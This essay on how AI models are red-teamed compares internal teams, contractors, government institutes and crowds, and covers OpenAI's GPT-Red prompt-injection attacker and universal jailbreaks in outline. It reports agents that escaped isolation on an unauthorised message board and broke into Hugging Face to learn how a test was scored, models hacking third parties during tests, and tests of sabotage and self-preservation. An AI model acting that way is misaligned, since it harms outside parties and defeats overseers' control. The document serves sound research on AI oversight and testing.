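OpenAI has an automated attacker that outsiders can't use. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this attacker, a model trained to make other models fail, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI tested it against the older model GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

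OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had a description of the system and had practised on a close simulation. Most outside attackers would have neither, so the result partly reflects the value of inside knowledge.

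The competition result is impressive, but a rate per scenario depends on the number of attempts, as earlier examples showed. The result also covers only one target and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red would outperform a doctor at finding bad medical advice.

The larger benefit may come from training. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on each production model since GPT-5.3. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

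OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in settings it had held back from training, which makes the low figure more credible. But GPT-Red had also helped to train the model it was attacking. A different attacker, using methods that GPT-Red never used, could still succeed much more often. OpenAI's staff also chose the scenarios and defined what counted as a successful attack.

Universities and small testing companies would struggle to build anything like GPT-Red, because OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases because criminals could use the same abilities. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI's account of how well GPT-Red works. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming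 alongside it.

### Conflicts of interest

Employees who find a serious flaw may have to tell their own company to delay a product. Feffer and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending something as drastic as blocking a release. None of the six exercises they studied stopped a release.

This fits their warning but is weak evidence for it. Developers proposed or made changes to reduce the risks, which may have been the right response in some cases. Several of the teams included outside experts, and the DEF CON exercise was a public event involving several companies' models, so it was poorly placed to stop any company's launch. The sample is also small. None of the six exercises stopped a release, but even if they had been chosen at random, the true share that do could be as high as 39% (the 95% upper bound).

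Pressure to release a product can affect a team without anyone lying. Suppose the travel insurer plans to launch its assistant in ten days when a tester finds the address flaw. A manager might ask whether the flaw really deserves a "high" severity grade, since few customers hold such long conversations. She might also exclude long conversations from the exercise and promise to test them later. Each sounds reasonable, because a delay would be certain and visible to everyone, while the harm might never happen. The tester also knows that the manager will help decide his next promotion.

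Employees may also know of conditions inside the company that would explain a flaw, such as an unrealistic deadline or an understaffed safety team. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) calls for red-teaming to examine the organisational conditions in which a model is built. Employees can see those conditions most clearly, although they also risk the most by describing them.

### A separate team with its own reporting line

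The usual reply is to separate the testers from the people building the product. Microsoft requires internal but independent red-teaming for its high-risk AI systems, and the red team usually reports to a different executive from the product team. It borrowed the idea from finance, where the people who check a risk model aren't those who built it. Microsoft argues that an independent team can be more objective and may notice harms that the developers overlooked. For systems that aren't high-risk, it accepts testing by the product team or by non-experts.

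This is an improvement because the insurer's product manager could no longer threaten the tester's promotion, and a severity grade would be harder to change quietly. The red team would still know the company's systems well and could work on unreleased versions. The definition Spring and Bawa use would still exclude the team's work, which seems too strict when the team can disagree with the developers and keep a record of the disagreement.

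But the two executives still work for the same company. If the red team wants a delay and the product team doesn't, someone above both has to decide, and that person is usually responsible for revenue as well as safety. The company also sets the red team's budget and can limit what it tests. The red team can only give advice unless a written policy gives it the power to stop a launch. Separating the teams also doesn't remove assumptions they share.

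A separate reporting line also can't align the company's interests with everyone else's. Suppose a product has a flaw with a 5% chance of causing £2 million of harm, of which the company would pay £500,000. Postponing the launch to fix the flaw would cost £60,000. The expected harm is £100,000, so the delay is worthwhile overall. But the company's expected loss is only £25,000, so even an honest red team would advise it to launch if the team considered only the company's finances.

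In a 2023 survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of the experts who responded at least somewhat agreed that laboratories developing the most advanced AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. External testers may be more willing to recommend stopping a release, but they often have no power to stop it. Feffer's team suggests mixed teams and some way to make the company disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded. The insurer could still launch its assistant with the address flaw, but it would have to explain why it had ignored the advice to wait.

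## What outside testers add and what they miss

Outside testers can offer what a developer's own staff often can't: expertise the company lacks, different assumptions about how people will use the system, and credibility with regulators, customers and the public. A company can easily buy the expertise without gaining any credibility.

An emergency doctor hired to test the travel insurer's assistant would know that some people having a heart attack complain only of nausea or a sore jaw, so she would try those symptoms as well as chest pains. A tourist with no medical knowledge, typing on a hotel computer because she has lost her phone, might discover that the assistant sends its security code to that phone, a problem the insurer's staff may have missed because they never imagined a customer without one.

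If an insurer has an outside doctor test its AI product but chooses what she tests and keeps her report, a regulator has to rely on the insurer's account of what she found. Her advice is just as useful to the engineers, but it gives people outside the company no new reason to trust the product.

Ahmad and colleagues write that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outside testing also seems to impress third parties. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the "extensive external red teaming" of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and the detailed system card that describes it. But OpenAI wrote the card, so readers depend on the company for most of what they know about the testers' work.

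### How OpenAI runs an external campaign

OpenAI has used outside experts to test its major models since 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which abilities have probably improved. Ideally, each area has a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause it. OpenAI then recruits outside experts suited to those areas, who refine or widen the list. For the o1 family of reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the campaign covered jailbreaks, planning for real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and AI research and development.

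Staff choose which version of the model the testers will use. Early versions without safeguards are often harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do. The released product has every safeguard, including monitoring and enforcement of the rules, but by then the public is exposed to any flaw.

The interface also affects what testers find. A programming interface lets them run many tests automatically, while the ordinary product is better for seeing what a customer would experience. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers side by side. The instructions given to testers range from an invitation to explore freely, which suits a search for new risks, to a fixed list of topics and threat models.

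The weak point of this process is that OpenAI's first list of priorities influences whom it invites. If the list contains biology and hacking, the team will be mostly biologists and hackers. They can suggest other areas, but they're unlikely to notice that the model gives tenants bad legal advice.

Open-ended testing has found flaws that existing plans did not cover. Outside testers of OpenAI's image generators found a class of disguised requests, known as visual synonyms, that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testing of DALL-E 3 revealed further gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm.

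A varied group of testers is useful for a speech model such as GPT-4o because the testers' own voices are part of the test. OpenAI used the range of voices and accents in the testers' recordings to check whether the model performed and refused requests consistently for different speakers. A few employees in one office could hardly have supplied the same range.

OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, relied heavily on testers' expertise, with priority given to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that the model might act autonomously or seek power. The testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could read. The discovery thus led to a new line of research, a benefit that a count of successful attacks would not include.

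None of these examples shows that OpenAI's staff had looked for the same flaws and missed them. A proper comparison would need an internal team and an external team to test the same version for a similar time, without seeing each other's results.

### What outsiders found in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and use a customer's connected accounts. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. Much of the outside testing therefore concerned biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives unusually specific figures.

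| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Hours not given | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | Three flaws that defeated some layers of defence but not all |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds of testing and repair | Seven universal attacks |

The 16 specialists considered 110 of their submissions unsafe. They flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. OpenAI fixed the problems in some of the 16 submissions above its threshold and decided that its rules allowed the content of others. It doesn't say how many were in each group, so the number of real flaws may be well below 16.

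The specialists' prompts also made for a harder test. OpenAI used a set of them to test the model's training without the outer layers of defence, and the model gave unsafe answers to about 12% of them, compared with about 3% for a filtered set of risky prompts that resembled ordinary traffic. A company that wrote its tests only from its usage logs would have found a much lower rate of unsafe answers.

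The UK institute's results are more serious because a universal attack works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute also had the best access. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. It could also test with particular safeguards switched off. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind all seven attacks.

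These attacks are probably the best evidence in the card that outsiders found something insiders had missed. The institute began with an older model, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI's staff had already known about the attacks, they would probably not have left them for outsiders to find. But early versions have unfinished defences, and OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the attacks before release.

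The card doesn't allow a direct comparison of internal and external testers. For prompt injection, it reports that several outside organisations worked in parallel with OpenAI's internal red team, but not how many flaws each side found. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. It could have safely published those counts and the number of flaws that both sides found, which would also have let readers roughly estimate how many both had missed.

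*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that red-teamers found flaws and OpenAI fixed them, so it's unclear how hard it would be to find more. A final round of tests on the repaired system, with the hours recorded, would help answer this. OpenAI planned to give the UK institute the updated system for further testing.

Besides finding three partial flaws, FAR.AI warned that the agent's defences relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models FAR.AI had tested in a comparable way. An employee who has tested only one company's models can't easily make that comparison.

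OpenAI also recruited some people because they lacked expertise in biology. A vendor hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds in other fields. They took two quizzes on producing known biological threats, one with the agent and one with ordinary resources such as search engines. On one threat, people with the agent averaged 50.5% and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%.

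OpenAI concluded that the agent didn't have a large effect. The study was designed to detect only a large one, and the published margins of error for the first threat range from a slight drop to a gain of about 15 percentage points. Still, the study included a comparison with ordinary resources, which red-teaming reports usually lack.

### The system card for Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that their system card has separate sections on testing by METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

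METR (2026) published its section, which covers the model's ability to automate AI research. METR was not paid, and it used API access, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable answers. METR wrote the first draft of the section, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version.

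Readers can't tell from METR's section whether outsiders found flaws that Anthropic's staff had missed, because METR was measuring an ability and some of its evidence came from Anthropic. Anthropic reported that METR's tests of the previous model, Fable 5.1, were consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. This agreement should make readers somewhat more confident in that assessment, but less so if both organisations relied on the same information.

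Outside evidence can be useful even when it doesn't reveal a flaw. A few days before the card came out, METR estimated in a separate report that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz cited this figure when he disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the new model hadn't reached one of its risk thresholds. Without METR's estimate, he would have had to argue from Anthropic's own evidence.

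### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. They looked for excessive flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly ordinary access when they tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which were already public. Both companies relaxed the external safeguards around their models. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it wasn't compatible with the API that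 Anthropic's tools supported best.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often.

A rival lab has expertise that few other outsiders can match, and it gains nothing by protecting the other company's launch. So Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would be. But each company had a reason to be polite, because the other was testing its models at the same time.

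The exercise couldn't show how safe the companies' products were, because the testers had relaxed the safeguards. Most of the scenarios were edge cases, so the results also don't show how often customers would encounter the same behaviour. The companies didn't intend the results as a like-for-like ranking. The findings couldn't affect the decision to release these models, because people were already using them. Both companies are also AI laboratories, so they may well share assumptions that a nurse or a teacher would question.

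### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from OpenAI's records. This was an investigation after the event, not a red-teaming exercise, but it shows how much outsiders can learn when a company gives them access.

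Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis.

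They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

METR's visit was originally planned for two days. At first, its investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that helped with planning but never touched Hugging Face. After METR asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out its limits, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, and METR expanded and revised its report considerably. If the work had ended after two days, as many outside exercises do, readers would have had a less complete account and perhaps no way of knowing it.

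Even with six days, the investigators couldn't answer several important questions. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

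The transcripts were also so long that METR, though independent of the company, gave much of the analysis to agents running the company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

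OpenAI commented on a draft of the report and could remove non-public information from it. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. Testers who take no money from a developer may still soften their criticism because they hope to be invited back.

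OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37 pages covered events before, during and after the attack, while METR and Redwood's 91 pages concentrated on about a week and on how the agents worked together. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz found the outside report far more revealing and complained that OpenAI had left most of his questions unanswered. This is one commentator's opinion, and OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's work. The outsiders clearly added detail, but the two reports don't allow a fair comparison of internal and external investigators.

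### Crowds and competitions

A competition can bring in far more testers than any company could hire. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, thousands of people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. Only 161 of them won money, an average of about $1,070 each, so the sponsors got a wide range of attempts at a low price.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the contest, so it wasn't independent of the industry. But the US government's AI safety institute helped judge it, and a judge who doesn't work for a sponsor makes the results more credible than a company's private contractor could.

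Crowds tend to concentrate on easy targets. If a contest pays $500 for any successful attack, and a tester expects to need two hours for an easy one and 40 for a hard one, the easy attack is worth $250 an hour and the hard one $12.50. The organisers would have to pay 20 times as much for the hard attack to make it equally attractive. Unpaid testers face a similar choice if they have limited time and want results. Anthropic's early crowdworkers behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic, and some reused a template for insults.

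Organisers can reduce the problem by paying more for severe or unfamiliar flaws than for variations on known ones, or by setting a single hard target. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applicants to find one universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT agent, the only model in scope, to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants could not win by submitting many trivial successes, but the bounty would not have rewarded them for finding other flaws, such as bad medical advice from the agent.

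Competitions also attract people who enjoy breaking AI systems. They are probably younger, more technical and more patient than the average customer, so even thousands of them can share the same assumptions. A hospital would learn more about its chatbot from 20 patients of different ages than from another 1,000 skilled attackers, unless it was worried about skilled attacks.

### Time, context and cost

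Outsiders often have too little time to learn how a system works. FAR.AI had 40 hours, which is one person's working week. Outsiders who test before release also tend to get a version that is still changing. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks before publication, and METR advised readers to consult its later, better-informed assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

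Without a special arrangement, outside testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, this rerouting happened every time, so a tester who published the score as Fable's would have been reporting Opus's. An Anthropic employee could have looked up which model had answered.

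Other organisations besides Anthropic and its partner have misunderstood each other about a test environment. After several models tried to hack outside organisations during safety tests, a source told Axios that the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In the UK's tests alone, the models took 19 actions aimed at third parties. Internal teams can make the same mistake, but when a second organisation is involved, each side has more chances to assume that the other has checked.

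Outsiders also raise more false alarms, since they know less about what the designers intended. In the ChatGPT agent campaign, the specialists called 110 submissions unsafe, and at most 16 of those exceeded OpenAI's threshold. The rest weren't necessarily mistakes, because an answer can be harmful without reaching a threshold for severe biological risk. But someone still had to review every submission. If each of the 179 took an expert two hours, the campaign would have needed 358 hours of review, or about 22 for each submission above the threshold.

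Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe behaviour. When they do, the developer shouldn't be too quick to call a tester's report a false alarm, since the tester may be right, as in the case of the insurer's emergency line.

Outside testing is also expensive, especially for small firms, and Ahmad's team expects testers to need more knowledge as models become more capable. The computing for METR's investigation cost more than five times the top of the range Microsoft gave for a typical outside exercise in 2024. Few companies will need to investigate 1,200 agents, but reading records of long agent runs is expensive for both internal and outside testers.

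Finally, the risk of leaks rises with the number of testers. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something, independently of the others, the risk of at least one leak is about 15% with 16 testers and 63% with 100. Some testers also have research or business interests, and early access could give them an unfair advantage over competitors. A developer can lower these risks by inviting fewer people or showing them less, but it will probably learn less from them.

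## Access, pay and publication rights of outside testers

Suppose two outside teams each report that they found no serious flaw in the same model. The first team spent three days using the public chat window and needed the developer's approval to publish. The second spent a month with access to internal logs and a version of the model without safeguards, and could publish its conclusions without that approval. The second team's report is much better evidence that the model is safe, even if the two reports are worded identically.

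Much of what developers have published about access, pay and publication rights concerns outside evaluations in general, including tests of what a model can do. The same terms affect red-teamers.

### Who sets the scope

Testers can't find flaws in areas they have agreed not to examine. IAPS told NIST that outside testers should have enough authority to choose the methods and scope of their tests. It also wanted standards for how developers select and pay testers, and for which results to report and to whom. Ideally, a separate body, such as an audit oversight board, would police conflicts of interest.

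UK AISI, the government institute that tested ChatGPT agent, sets its own priorities, including chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society and models that act autonomously. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes both open-ended projects, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a question about a model's abilities, and narrower reviews of OpenAI's own work. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to assess the method and results. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to some of the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting others.

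OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the major laboratories could run such large experiments. That is reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the company's experiments is unlikely to find a danger those experiments didn't cover.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access.

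| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": testers see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

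Testers who get a version of the model without safeguards can still have only black-box access. They see what the model will do when it doesn't refuse, but not how it arrives at its answers. Some black-box testers also get the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

Grey-box access can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Yes". A tester who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to read that chance from a single attempt, at least for an answer this short.

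Access to documents and logs can matter as much as access to the model. An outsider with the travel insurer's list of recent engineering changes could have worked out that summaries of long conversations might omit a failed identity check. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, the company provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

Short testing periods before release also limit what testers can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other end of their scale is an assessment lasting more than 20 working days. Extra time lets testers design new tests, repeat surprising results and correct their own mistakes, which can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. It also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

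### Whether queries alone are enough

The main objection to query-only access is that testers may find no dangerous ability only because a filter hid it or a usage limit stopped them too early. Charnock's team argues that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also lets them check the developer's claims, for example that it ran its own tests on a specially trained version of the model.

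Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, told NIST that testers who see only inputs and outputs can form a theory about why a model misbehaves but often can't verify it. Apollo recommended adding methods that examine a model's internals as those methods improve.

These arguments are strongest when a tester has to support a claim that a model is safe. An auditor who has to confirm that a model can't help someone build a weapon needs more access than the ordinary interface provides. That interface may be enough for someone looking for flaws in a shop's chatbot, since simple attacks often work.

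### The security reply

OpenAI gives testers public or production-ready models by default. It provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it, but requires strict security measures. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, supports secure, "fit-for-purpose" outside assessments "where appropriate", wording that gives its members wide discretion over when to allow them.

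The risks behind this caution are real. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can retrain a model or study its filters may learn how to defeat them. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally pass one company's knowledge to another.

Attackers also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It considered both near misses and spent more on security.

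METR also limits what its own staff know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

Developers can give testers more access than a public chat window without handing over a copy of the model. Charnock's team recommends interfaces that let testers take some internal measurements without getting the model's parameters, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Developers could also issue temporary accounts and record which files each tester opens. For the most sensitive material, they could use supervised rooms on their own premises, as other industries do. A tester might read the design of a filter there, run her tests on the company's computers and leave only with notes the company had checked.

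Supervised access protects the developer better than the tester. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also have secrets, which current methods don't protect well enough. These secrets need protection because, as Apollo wrote in its comments to NIST, developers who know how outsiders will test a model may train it to pass, even unconsciously, without fixing the underlying risk. A tester who works on the company's computers may reveal every prompt she tries. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain evaluators' data, which reduces this problem, though evaluators still have to trust it to keep its word.

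### Who pays

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor may still want to be hired again. If a testing company earns £400,000 of its £500,000 annual income from one developer, it risks most of its income by offending that developer. The same contract would matter much less to a company with an annual income of £10 million.

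Donors fund most of METR's work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading developers, although it accepts a significant amount of free model use. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably survive financially if a developer stopped working with it. But it would lose access to that company's unreleased models and internal documents.

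Few testers have donors on this scale. An article in Tech Policy Press describes charitable funding for outside assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first instalment. A pooled fund would weaken the financial link between a tester and any one developer, but the industry would still supply all the money, so developers shouldn't choose who receives it. IAPS suggested public funding or publicly provided computing instead.

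### Confidentiality and the right to publish

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has published excerpts from its contracts. In one excerpt, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and any work a tester produced using them. Each version of a model counts as a separate model.

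Suppose a contractor finds a flaw in a test version in March, and OpenAI fixes it before releasing a different version in May. Under that excerpt, the March version is still a non-public model, so the contractor needs permission to publish what that version did. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets do not.

OpenAI has approved several outside reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. These reports show that testers can publish under such terms, but not how often OpenAI refused permission or how much testers softened their drafts to get it.

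The excerpts also make the agreement's terms confidential, so a contractor that thought it had too little access might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that the contract was the reason. Without a right to report such limits, testers may have to either publish a misleadingly confident result or publish nothing.

METR has negotiated broader rights. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, but they had no editorial control. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) examined five redactions, each labelled with a reason. It accepted the reasons for four, which concerned intellectual property or commercial sensitivity, and suggested a more precise label for the fifth, which concerned public safety.

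Anthropic made much larger cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

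These rights are valuable because they let readers know roughly what has been left out. Readers still can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Even if a developer can't change a tester's conclusions, it can redact so much of the evidence that readers have little reason to accept them.

### Three arrangements compared

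The table shows typical terms, though individual agreements vary. The contractor's column draws largely on OpenAI's published terms.

| Term | Paid contractor | Government institute | Unpaid independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreed with the developer | The institute's own priorities, but voluntary access limits which unreleased models it can test | The researcher's choice |
| Access | Production-ready model by default; deeper if the developer agrees | By agreement; sometimes includes versions without safeguards and internal documents | Usually the public product |
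| Time before release | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Usually none |
| Pay | From the developer, ideally regardless of the results | Public money | None from the developer |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | By agreement, plus any government secrecy rules | Usually only the product's terms of service |
| Review before publication | Developer's approval | By agreement; the government may also withhold results | None |
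| Right to report limited access | Only if the contract allows it | Depends on the agreement | Yes |

No column is best on every term. METR doesn't fit any column because it takes no fee but signs agreements in return for deep access.

Even when an outside tester has an agreement with a government, the government may not see the results. Scale AI, which tests models commercially, announced an agreement with the US government's AI safety institute under which developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones.

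The label "third-party" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies. OpenAI uses it for its paid assessors. Longpre and Appel call contracted testers "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for researchers who have no contract with the developer, though they acknowledge grey areas.

### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the two companies were expanding their work with outsiders amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

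Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but METR's November report showed that the company can still remove much of the evidence.

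OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with staff from four outside organisations. They can see some internal models and training processes, speak to some employees, and publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained that the programme was far less than the company had promised.

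Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Evaluators at Apollo, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

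The restriction on conversations matters because employees often know what an outsider has failed to ask. An employee might hesitate to warn an evaluator about a rushed test if OpenAI had to join the conversation. Private contact would make leaks more likely, but the company could reduce that risk by holding evaluators to the same confidentiality rules as staff.

Some critics doubt that better access would be enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict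 of interest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Gyges is right about authority, because a company can end access it granted voluntarily. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published that second finding. Still, one public disagreement doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as friends at the company affecting which questions METR thinks are worth asking.

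### Alliances and minimum standards

Microsoft has taken a broader approach with its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes partnerships with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve testing. These partners could bring language skills and local knowledge that Microsoft's own red team lacks. Their independence depends on who funds them, who chooses the targets and whether they need permission to publish. A university team that Microsoft pays to test a product Microsoft has chosen is much closer to a contractor than to an independent researcher.

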